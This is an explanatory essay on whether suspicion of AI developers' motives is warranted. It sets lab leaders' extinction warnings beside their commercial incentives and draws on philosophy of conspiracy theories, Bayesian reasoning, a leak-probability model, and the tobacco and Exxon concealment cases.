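# Suspicion of AI developers' motives: what is warranted and what is conspiratorial

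## The suspicions and how they arose

Voters, journalists and politicians now doubt whether the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence do so for the reasons their leaders give in public. The doubt arose because leaders of several of these companies have warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. People who find that combination hard to believe have offered their own explanations. Documents and testimony support some of these explanations, but others are based on little more than how strange the combination seems.

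### The companies and what they want to build

An AI developer, or "lab", is a company that trains the most capable AI models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents. With help from outside experts, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French firm Mistral. Arguments about motive mostly concern OpenAI and Anthropic, because their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both warned of disaster while leading companies at the front of the field.

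Several labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a given model meets that definition is partly a matter of judgment. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

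The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and says that many leading companies openly aim to build it in the coming decade. The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, so it is not a neutral source on the companies' ambitions. But the companies do not dispute this. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and explained why they were building them.

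In this debate, racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible to avoid falling behind rivals, with less caution as a result. Pacing, the opposite policy, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI warned early on, in its charter, that late-stage development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing and help if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first.

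The warnings are about existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning in *Existential Risks*, where he defined it as a risk of wiping out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limiting its potential. Applied to AI, it usually means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A conventional world war, however terrible, would not count under Bostrom's definition because humanity could eventually recover.

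### Warning and building

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the AI race stopped, quote the line in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column set that estimate beside the $7.3 billion he had raised for Anthropic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence,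 as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

An engineer who gave a bridge a one-in-ten chance of falling would stop building it. Why don't they?

The developers' answer has changed little in a decade. OpenAI's charter stated that advocacy alone would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turned out. In 2023 its leaders defended building superintelligence on the grounds that it would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies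 that govern it.

This justification depends largely on the premise that someone will build powerful AI regardless. If that is true, a careful company may lower the risk by taking part, but if it is false, each new careful company adds another competitor to the race. No argument can change the fact that someone who simply wanted to build the most powerful technology in the world and get rich from it would also have good reason to offer the same justification.

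Hence the rival explanations. Four are in circulation:

- AI leaders secretly expect a collapse of society and race ahead anyway.
- The warnings are a commercial plot, in which talk of danger advertises the product, draws investment and helps the companies shape the rules in their own favor.
- AI leaders mean their warnings, and they race because each expects its rivals to carry on if it stops.
- The critics of AI are themselves the conspiracy, a concerted effort to hold the technology back under cover of invented dangers.

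A conspiracy here means a secret agreement between two or more people to bring something about, usually to others' harm. The commercial plot and the plot among critics both require a conspiracy. A secret expectation of collapse involves one only if the leaders share that expectation and agree to hide it. Racing under pressure doesn't require one, because companies can pressure each other to move faster without ever communicating.

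### From 2015 to September 2026

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously, and could do just as much harm if it were built badly or misused. They also wrote that freedom from financial obligations would let them concentrate on doing good. Suspicion had less basis in 2015 than it did later, because OpenAI had no shareholders who could profit from talk of danger.

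That changed as more money came in. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which presented itself as the more safety-minded company. By September 2026 the two companies were competing intensely and each was preparing to go public, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

The warnings reached a wide public in 2023. In March, Musk and many others in the field signed a letter calling for a voluntary six-month pause in AI development, without support from executives of the major AI companies. Reports soon followed that Musk was backing his own chatbot. On 30 May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. The single-sentence statement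 ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but does not call for a pause. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), which appeared the same day, quoted the columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who noted that the center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The article added that Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and so gained a say when lawmakers wrote it. Merchant was pointing to a visible incentive, while Kantrowitz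 was guessing at a hidden connection, for which an undisclosed list of donors is weak evidence.

For three years this was mostly an argument among people who followed the industry, but it became a national one within a single week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Amodei published his essay calling for slower development on the 12th. On the 14th President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax and the efforts against AI a "SICK conspiracy", in posts described in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The statements by the researcher, the chief executive and the president each raised questions about the speaker's motives.

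### Belief, incentive and motive

That question conflates belief, incentive and motive, which can differ. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation might advise a patient to have one. His belief is what he takes to be true, in this case that the operation will help. His incentive is the fee, which makes operating attractive whatever he believes. His motive is the reason he actually acts on, which could be the patient's recovery, the money, or a mix of the two that he couldn't separate himself.

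The bill shows the surgeon's fee, but the fee does not show that he is lying. He might have given the same advice on a fixed salary. He might know the operation is useless and recommend it for the money, which would be fraud. Or years of fees may have biased his judgment, so that he sincerely sees borderline cases as clear ones and recommends too much surgery. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means coming to believe what it suits one to believe. A patient cannot tell from a single recommendation which explanation is true.

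The four accounts of AI leaders differ in the same way. People who call the warnings a commercial plot are claiming that the leaders do not believe the danger is what they say it is, or do not care whether it is. Showing that the warnings are profitable establishes only the incentive. People who think the leaders are racing under pressure accept both that incentive and the leaders' sincerity. People who think the leaders secretly expect collapse are attributing a hidden belief to them, for which their public statements can be at best indirect evidence. People who see a conspiracy among the critics instead ask what those sounding the alarm stand to gain.

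Dave Karpf often dissects technology executives' manifestos and is no admirer of the industry, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he says he thinks Amodei believes what he writes about the danger. He objects that this concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. But the share sale fits ambition and sincere strategy about equally well, since someone who thinks a careful company must stay at the front of the field also needs the money that a sale brings.

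### What motives settle and what they don't

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whether talk of AI danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Even if a surgeon cares only about his fee, a scan will show whether the patient's appendix is inflamed. To find out whether AI is dangerous, they argue, one has to study the technology and ask whether anyone could make an AI that stayed friendly after it surpassed human intelligence. They have a book to sell and long careers as advocates of the view that AI is dangerous, but by their own argument that counts neither for nor against it.

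Their point needs one qualification. Most people cannot examine the technology for themselves and have to rely on what others tell them, and then the speaker's motives do affect how much a warning is worth as evidence. Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if it is not)

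Suppose, for illustration, that a listener starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company would be three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an unreal one, its warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a one in four chance. If the listener then learns that warnings sell products and that the company would have issued this one whether or not the danger was real, the estimate returns to one in ten. Proof of a commercial motive can therefore cancel the evidence that the warning seemed to supply. It cannot lower the estimate below its starting point unless companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger, which would need a separate argument. People often make the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because the company profits from making it.

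Discounting one witness also doesn't discredit the others. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to be free to speak about the harm AI might do. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and a sales strategy at OpenAI cannot explain warnings made before the company was founded.

A developer's motives matter most when outsiders have nothing to inspect. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", an AI able to do some of the work of building its successors, and that this raised serious unsolved safety questions. Readers with no access to the system can do little except ask how reliable the company is and what it gains if people believe it.

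A patient may accept a surgeon's diagnosis and still not want the surgeon to write the hospital's rules on when to operate. Karpf's better argument is likewise about power, and it does not require him to read Amodei's mind. He writes that it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation "even if we grant the good intentions of its leaders". His example is banking, where government supervisors work inside the banks because the law requires it and the state can impose ruinous fines. Karpf expects the AI industry to capture its monitors if they have no such force behind them.

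Many Americans seem to have reached a similar position without settling what the executives privately think. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. But they have not dismissed the warnings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm other people. The poll also found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which would apply whether or not executives are sincere.

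## How to tell a warranted conspiracy theory from an unwarranted one

Two of the four accounts of AI leaders' behavior, the commercial plot and the plot among critics, allege a conspiracy. That alone is no reason to reject them. President Nixon's aides conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary, and members of President Reagan's staff secretly funded rebels in Nicaragua with money from arms sales to Iran. Many philosophers prefer to define a conspiracy theory neutrally, as an explanation of events that gives a conspiracy a central role, whether or not it is true. Anyone who accepts the standard history of either affair believes a conspiracy theory in this sense.

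People have to decide whether to believe a conspiracy theory before they know whether it is true, so they need some other way to distinguish a case like Watergate from the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings. Philosophers have worked on this problem for three decades without finding a formula, and several of them doubt that there is one. But their arguments do suggest questions that anyone can ask about a particular allegation.

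### Loose ends and spreading distrust

*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley 1999) uses as its main example the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Federal prosecutors said that Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran, had planned the attack with Terry Nichols to avenge the deaths in a federal raid at Waco, Texas. Doubters pointed to details that did not fit this account well. McVeigh drove away in a car without license plates, and a state trooper stopped him within an hour and a half. Early news reports suggested that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had received a warning, and the doubters said that none of its staff had been in the building.

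Keeley calls such details errant data. Some go unexplained by the official account, like the reports of a warning. Others seem to contradict it, like the missing plates, which are hard to reconcile with a competent ringleader. A conspiracy theory can explain both kinds. In one such theory, ATF agents knew of the plot, planned to foil it at the last moment to repair their reputation after Waco, lost track of the bombers and then let McVeigh take the blame. This theory accounts for the official facts as well as the errant data. No rival explains as much, which is a large part of the theory's appeal.

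Keeley thinks an unwarranted conspiracy theory explains too much. Witnesses misremember, and reporters make mistakes in the first hours after a bombing, so some of the available data about any large event are false. Even the best account will leave some data unexplained. An AI executive's bunker or a campaign group's undisclosed donor may be a clue, but someone who looked hard enough would find a few oddities in most companies and campaigns.

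Keeley defends conspiracy theories against a more common complaint, that nothing could ever prove them wrong because believers can always say the plotters hid the evidence well. Physicists can assume that neutrinos are not trying to avoid detection, but people investigating Nixon could not assume the same of him. A reporter who dropped every theory that the White House appeared to have refuted would have dropped the Watergate story.

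His own objection is that keeping the theory requires distrusting more and more people. The FBI and journalists investigated the bombing and reported no ATF plot, so a believer has to suppose that they joined the cover-up. With each failed search, a theory about a few frightened agents grows into one about much of the government and the press. Yet people rely on such institutions for nearly everything they know, even that gold is an element, which few have checked for themselves. Someone who rejects enough sources to save the theory has none left to support it. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial, since anyone able to fake the murder of six million people could also have faked the rest of the Second World War.

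Spreading distrust suggests that a conspiracy theory is unwarranted but does not prove it. Keeley lists five features of the theories that worry him: they contradict an official account, attribute wicked aims, connect apparently unrelated events, posit well-guarded secrets and rely on errant data. But he concedes that Watergate and Iran-Contra have all five. Unwarranted theories can be recognized over time, as years pass and the expected evidence does not appear.

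It is unclear how many years a theory must go without new evidence before it deserves suspicion. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, points out that Keeley was writing only four years after the bombing, and that many journalists probably thought the early Watergate stories were poorly supported. Dentith accepts that a long time without new evidence warrants suspicion, but only a weak kind that helps people with limited time decide what to investigate first. Someone still has to investigate the theory before calling it false.

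### One theory at a time, or all of them together

Particularists such as Dentith think people should judge each conspiracy theory on the evidence for and against it. Generalists think conspiracy theories as a class justify doubt before anyone looks at the details. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced the two terms in 2010, and most philosophers who write on the subject have since called themselves particularists.

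Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, uses a minimal definition of conspiracy: a group of people have a plan, take steps to keep the public from noticing, and want to achieve some end. This definition includes surprise parties, which Dentith accepts because narrower definitions settle in advance whether conspiracy theories can be warranted. If a plot stops being a proper conspiracy once someone exposes it, as the philosopher Pete Mandik has argued, then nobody can ever have good evidence of one. Dentith therefore counts exposed cases such as Volkswagen's, in which the company built diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests and senior staff blamed the testers.

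To decide whether a conspiracy is the best explanation of an event, Dentith considers how likely it was beforehand, how likely the evidence makes it, and how it compares with other explanations. The comparison can matter most. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer and critic of Vladimir Putin, died in London in 2006 after someone put polonium-210, a rare radioactive poison, in his tea. One theory was that the Russian state killed him, and another was that dissidents did it to frame Putin. Both are conspiracy theories, so that label doesn't help us choose between them. A British public inquiry examined the evidence and concluded that elements of the Russian security service had ordered the killing, very likely with Putin's approval.

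Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, agrees that the evidence must decide in the end, but denies that everyone should start out neutral. He reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for allegations that conflict with the consensus of people whose credentials and positions make them authorities on the matter, and looks at how such allegations have fared. When the *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, theories linking the ship to Hillary Clinton soon followed. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address in front of 17 flags, some QAnon followers found a message in the number, because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet. People produce a huge number of theories like these, and nearly all of them are false, so a new one starts with a low probability, which evidence has to raise.

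Harris warns that believers can adjust almost any false theory to fit whatever evidence turns up, so a good fit alone is weak support for a theory.

Authorities can lie, as Soviet officials did on a grand scale, but Harris argues that even unreliable authorities may be the best available guide to what not to believe. Nutrition scientists are notorious for changing their advice, but a claim about food that they all dispute is still doubtful. *Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) points out that people can also fake the look of an official account and so mislead both experts and the public, a problem that Harris's answer does not solve.

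Stokes (2018) reaches a similar caution on ethical grounds in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*. He argues that conspiracy theorizing is a social practice with a history and a stock of familiar explanations, and that this history gives people some reason to doubt new conspiracy theories. Accusing others of a conspiracy also has moral downsides, so he thinks people should be reluctant even to entertain such theories. He rejects strict generalism, but this reluctance would in practice keep a great many theories from being seriously investigated. In *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, Basham objects that this is still generalism and settles the question before thinking about it.

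Harris's argument is weaker when applied to suspicions about AI companies. The low starting probability he gives conspiracy theories depends on their contradicting a consensus, and no body of independent experts has studied what Sam Altman or Dario Amodei privately believes. Harris does not count an allegation as a conspiracy theory when the authorities have no clear consensus against it, so the poor record of theories like QAnon is not direct evidence against such an allegation. Stokes's worry still applies in full, because these accusations name living people.

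Part of the disagreement is over what "conspiracy theory" means. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, observe that if the term covers every explanation involving a conspiracy, particularism is trivially true, since everyone accepts that Watergate happened. If it covers only unfounded allegations, generalism is trivially true instead. They propose dropping both labels and asking separately what the term should mean and whether the bad theories have faults in common. Under any definition, a person could be a "lumper", who looks for common faults, or a "splitter", who focuses on the differences.

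Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that particularists argue for their definition rather than merely stipulate it. In their view, researchers who want to find out what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories cannot begin by defining them as defective. They see the distinction between lumpers and splitters as the division between generalists and particularists under new names. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, grant that the two sides have been talking past each other, each correct in its own vocabulary, but they think a real dispute remains over the ordinary concept. On their analysis, generalism follows because a conspiracy theory in the everyday sense is, by definition, undermined by its conflict with the testimony of people better placed to know.

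In practice, Boudry and Napolitano have the stronger case in this exchange. The two camps disagree about where to start, but both would examine the evidence and both recognize warning signs. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, defends a generalism limited to theories with certain bad features. Dentith's list of suspicious kinds includes theories that recycle a discredited story and theories whose alleged plotters had strong reasons to defect but never did. Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier, who co-signed the reply by Dentith and Tsapos, added a comment calling himself a "local generalist" because he thinks some clusters of theories deserve suspicion. Someone with a specific charge against a company can use warning signs from both camps without settling the question of labels.

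### Five tests

Five questions come out of this literature:

- What exactly is hidden?
- Is there evidence of agreement, or only of parallel conduct?
- How many people must keep quiet?
- Does the evidence favor this theory over its rivals?
- What would refute it?

The questions about secrecy and agreement come from Dentith's definition, under which a conspiracy requires both secrecy and a shared plan. The question about how many people are involved comes from the worry that some would defect, and the comparison with rival explanations comes from Dentith's account of the best explanation. The question about refutation is on the list because a believer can expand the plot to avoid giving up the theory, as Keeley's believer does by claiming the FBI is part of it.

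Suspicion is warranted when the evidence supports it better than it supports rival explanations and the person who holds it can say what would refute it. It is conspiratorial when the person assumes a hidden plan and counts missing or contrary evidence as further proof. These terms describe how someone holds a belief, so a conspiratorial suspicion can still turn out to be true by luck.

### What is hidden, and who agreed to hide it?

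A charge of secrecy against an AI company is worth checking if it specifies what is being hidden and who knows it. The charge that AI companies know more than they say is true but too vague to be useful, since every company keeps secrets, including salaries and unfinished products. Anthropic would profit from a reputation for safety, but that is no secret and doesn't take a conspiracy to explain. Suppose someone alleged instead that the company's researchers had told its executives the danger was imaginary, and that the executives went on warning the public anyway. That charge would be specific enough to check, because if it were true, there would be traces in emails and people's memories.

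People also tend to assume that companies doing the same thing have agreed to do it. Two gas stations on the same corner may raise their prices on the same morning because their owners met the night before, or because each owner can read the other's sign. American courts have long had to distinguish between the two, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade but does not forbid them to behave alike.

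In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers sued the regional telephone companies that had grown out of the old AT&T monopoly. They alleged that each company had obstructed newcomers in its own territory and that none had seriously tried to compete in its neighbors' territories, and from this they inferred an agreement. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the case failed at the outset because a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and a former monopolist might well stay out of its neighbors' territories in the hope that they would stay out of its own.

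The Court gave examples of parallel conduct that would suggest an agreement, such as several competitors making a complex and unprecedented change in prices at the same moment for no other discernible reason. By the same reasoning, similar warnings from several AI labs are poor evidence of a pact if each lab would have issued them anyway, given the same technology and investors. A message in which two companies agreed on what to tell the public about danger would be good evidence. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction did act together, but in public.

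Twombly concerned what a plaintiff must allege at the outset of a lawsuit. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the proof of a conspiracy is largely in the hands of the alleged conspirators. The rule puts customers with a good case at a disadvantage, because they can't see the companies' files until a court lets them. His point also applies to journalists, who can't compel anyone to hand over documents. Outside court, it makes sense to require less evidence for demanding documents than for believing in a conspiracy. Suspiciously similar conduct can justify a demand for documents even when it doesn't prove a pact.

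### How many people must keep quiet?

Keeley argued that big organizations leak because they contain too many people with too many different agendas. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the idea in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which the journal PLOS ONE published in 2016. He assumed that each person in on a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used that figure as the yearly rate at which exposures strike at random, which gives, over t years:

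chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

To estimate p, he used three secrets that had been exposed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. The NSA case gave the lowest estimate, and so the most favorable to conspirators, at about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has an even chance of lasting six years.

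If 5,000 people share a secret, the chance that somebody exposes it in any one year is 1 − 0.999996^5000, or about 0.0198. Over five years, that adds up to 0.099, which makes the chance of exposure 1 − e^(−0.099), or only about 9 percent. Under the model, exposure is much more likely for very large plots. Grimes estimated that faking the Moon landings would have taken 411,000 people, and for them the formula gives a 95 percent chance of exposure in under four years.

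The formula's result mostly reflects the value assumed for p. The FBI case, with Grimes's figures of 500 people and six years, implies a rate about sixty times higher, which gives the same 5,000 people a 97 percent chance of exposure. If the true rate is a tenth of Grimes's lowest estimate, the chance is about 1 percent.

There are good reasons to distrust the assumption, and they do not all bias the estimate of how likely each person is to talk in the same direction. Grimes could sample only secrets that had been exposed, and including those still hidden would lower the estimate. But he also counted every NSA employee as knowing about the surveillance. If far fewer knew, each of them was more likely to talk than he supposed. Tuskegee was hardly a secret, since the doctors published articles about it for decades. People also do not leak independently of one another. A resignation may encourage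 others to resign, and a prosecution may silence a whole department.

Oddly, the formula also never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know, because the yearly rate cannot exceed one. Grimes's 2016 correction addressed a different fault, in the equations for groups that shrink as their members die. Those equations originally let the total chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible. The fault did not affect the formula for a group of constant size.

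What each person knows and stands to gain by talking matters more than how many people are involved. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. Dentith adds that these incentives can change, for instance when a new government would reward a witness whom the old one would have punished, and that only a few people may know the full extent of a well-organized plot. Faking an AI lab's research on dangerous behavior would require many researchers, any of whom could quit and become famous by exposing it, whereas a chief executive can keep a private opinion secret alone. Even for a secret shared by five executives, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 0.02 percent chance of exposure in ten years, so the lack of a leak is practically no evidence that the secret doesn't exist.

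### Weighing the evidence against rival explanations

The rule for updating odds that applied to warnings of danger also applies to conspiracies. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts by giving a commercial plot a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. She then notices a sign that is twice as likely if the plot is real than if it isn't. That doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10 percent. If she had instead found an internal document in which executives agree to exaggerate the danger, and such a document is a hundred times as likely if the plot is real, the odds would become 100 to 19, or about 84 percent.

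Most people who believe in a plot rely on many small signs rather than one incriminating document. If five signs are independent, and each is twice as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't, together they multiply the odds of a plot by 32, which raises a probability of 5 percent to about 63 percent. But five articles that repeat one anonymous source count as only one sign. The signs are also misleading if the believer collected every suspicious detail and ignored the innocent ones.

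Evidence supports a conspiracy theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under the competing explanation. An executive who warns about AI is about as likely to profit from the warning if he is sincere as if he is not, so his profit multiplies the odds that he is insincere by about one, and a 5 percent probability stays at about 5 percent. Much of what circulates as proof of bad faith is equally likely under either explanation.

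People also differ in how likely they think wrongdoing is before they see the evidence. Dentith uses infidelity as an example. A little evidence justifies suspicion in a world where 99 percent of people cheat on their partners, but it takes a great deal in a world where 99 percent are faithful. Suppose someone finds a hotel receipt that is ten times as likely if their partner is cheating. The probability of cheating rises to 99.9 percent in the first world, but only to about 9 percent in the second. Two people can likewise read the same email from an AI company and reach very different conclusions without either reasoning badly, because only one began with the history of corporate fraud in mind.

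The same calculation can take into account that no plot has been exposed. If a real plot would have had a 97 percent chance of being exposed by now, the 5 percent probability that it exists drops to about 0.15 percent. If the chance of exposure was only 9 percent, the probability drops only to about 4.6 percent.

### What would refute it?

The arithmetic also shows why not every result can count as confirmation. The probability a person assigns to a theory before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the probabilities she would assign after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would raise the probability, another must lower it. Someone who holds that a lab's silence about risk shows it is hiding something must therefore treat a frank risk report as at least slight evidence that it is not. She can't also call the report a distraction and count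 it as proof that the lab is hiding something.

Keeley's defense of the Watergate reporters still holds. They were entitled to give a White House denial no weight, since guilty and innocent officials would both have issued one, but not to count it as evidence for their theory. Their theory was also testable. They followed the burglars' money to the president's re-election committee, and if it had led somewhere else, they would have had much less of a story.

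A person who suspects a plot should be able to say, before any internal documents become public, what she would expect them to show if she were wrong. For the claim that AI leaders do not believe their own warnings, one example would be private messages that they never expected to become public and that express the same fears as their public statements. If she would dismiss those messages as part of the act, no document could change her mind, and her suspicion no longer depends on evidence.

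### Two cases of corporate concealment

In 1953 new research linking smoking to cancer alarmed smokers and investors. That December the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement disputed the research and promised that the industry would pay for more. The US government sued in 1999 under racketeering law, and after a nine-month trial Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

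The charge identified exactly what the tobacco companies had hidden, which was their own knowledge. In 1963 the top lawyer at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. There was plenty of evidence that the companies had agreed to act together, including the hotel meeting and the research committee and lobbying institute they ran jointly. The obvious rival explanation was honest doubt, but the internal papers were far more likely to exist if the companies were lying. Files full of private skepticism that matched the companies' public skepticism would have badly damaged the government's case.

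Many thousands of people worked in the industry, but far fewer saw the damaging research, and lawyers controlled many of the documents. The secret lasted until the 1990s, when a paralegal copied thousands of pages, Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, spoke in public, and lawsuits forced the release of millions more pages. That it lasted so long is a reason to be cautious about relying on Grimes. Keeley's symptom never appeared. People who suspected the tobacco companies did not have to distrust more and more people and institutions, because medical journals and the Surgeon General agreed with them about cigarettes.

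Applying these tests would not have exposed the companies early. In 1960, a careful person could point to an obvious incentive and a joint advertisement, but would have had to withhold judgment about a conspiracy that was real. This drawback of requiring evidence is also the best argument for laws that give investigators access to company files.

Exxon is a less clear-cut case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts proved accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 degrees Celsius per decade, give or take 0.04, which is close to what happened. On a scale where 100 percent is a perfect forecast, they averaged 72 percent, while the NASA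 scientist James Hansen's influential 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66 percent. Yet in 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as resting on unproven models or "sheer speculation".

Exxon hid less than the slogan "Exxon knew" suggests. Its scientists published much of their climate work in journals, and academic scientists were making similar forecasts. But the public could not see how far the company's statements had drifted from the advice its own managers were getting. Exxon did not need a pact with other companies to keep that hidden, although it did take part in industry campaigns that stressed doubt about the science. No court has found against Exxon as Kessler did against the cigarette makers. Exxon rejects the accusation, and in 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to prove a different charge, that Exxon misled investors about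 how it accounted for the costs of climate regulation.

Supran and his colleagues could check the forecasts against thermometer records, so their main result does not depend on guessing what anyone believed. It establishes what Exxon's scientists had worked out. The forecasts cannot show whether Raymond disbelieved his own words, because the head of an oil company has a strong incentive to convince himself before he convinces others.

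## The view that AI leaders secretly expect collapse and race anyway

Some people believe that AI leaders privately expect society to collapse, have arranged to survive it, and are racing ahead anyway. They base this mostly on land purchases, old interviews and secondhand accounts of private conversations. Exxon's critics, by contrast, could compare the company's statements with its own scientists' forecasts.

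Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, an October 2025 article, contrasts the stockpiles and shelters of technology billionaires with their talk of a future in which AI cures disease and frees everyone from work. A cruder version appears in Stacy (2026), in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, which declares that "The rumor is not a rumor" and that the people digging "would very much prefer you weren't paying attention". Neither sets the argument out in steps, but a careful version would go like this:

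1. Leaders of AI companies are preparing for a catastrophe.
2. People prepare for what they expect.
3. In public, these leaders describe a much rosier future.
4. Therefore they expect a collapse and are concealing it.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its second premise, because an executive can say anything on a stage but would be unlikely to build a shelter against a disaster he thought imaginary. Executives who think they can escape would also have less reason to stop, which might explain why they carry on. Harrison Dupré ends with this point, writing that the billionaires have what they need to "ride the consequences of their own actions out".

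### Three different collapses

People who hold this view often don't specify what they think will collapse. In one version AI kills everyone, and in another it takes so many jobs that the economy and public order collapse. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has publicly warned of something close to the second, according to *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026).

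In the third version, the public turns on the rich people who built the technology. Domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told Evan Osnos of The New Yorker in January 2017 that some wealthy people feared a backlash against Silicon Valley over artificial intelligence. Osnos' article, *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), also quoted the entrepreneur Max Levchin, who liked to ask friends "worried about the pitchforks" how much they had given to their local homeless shelter.

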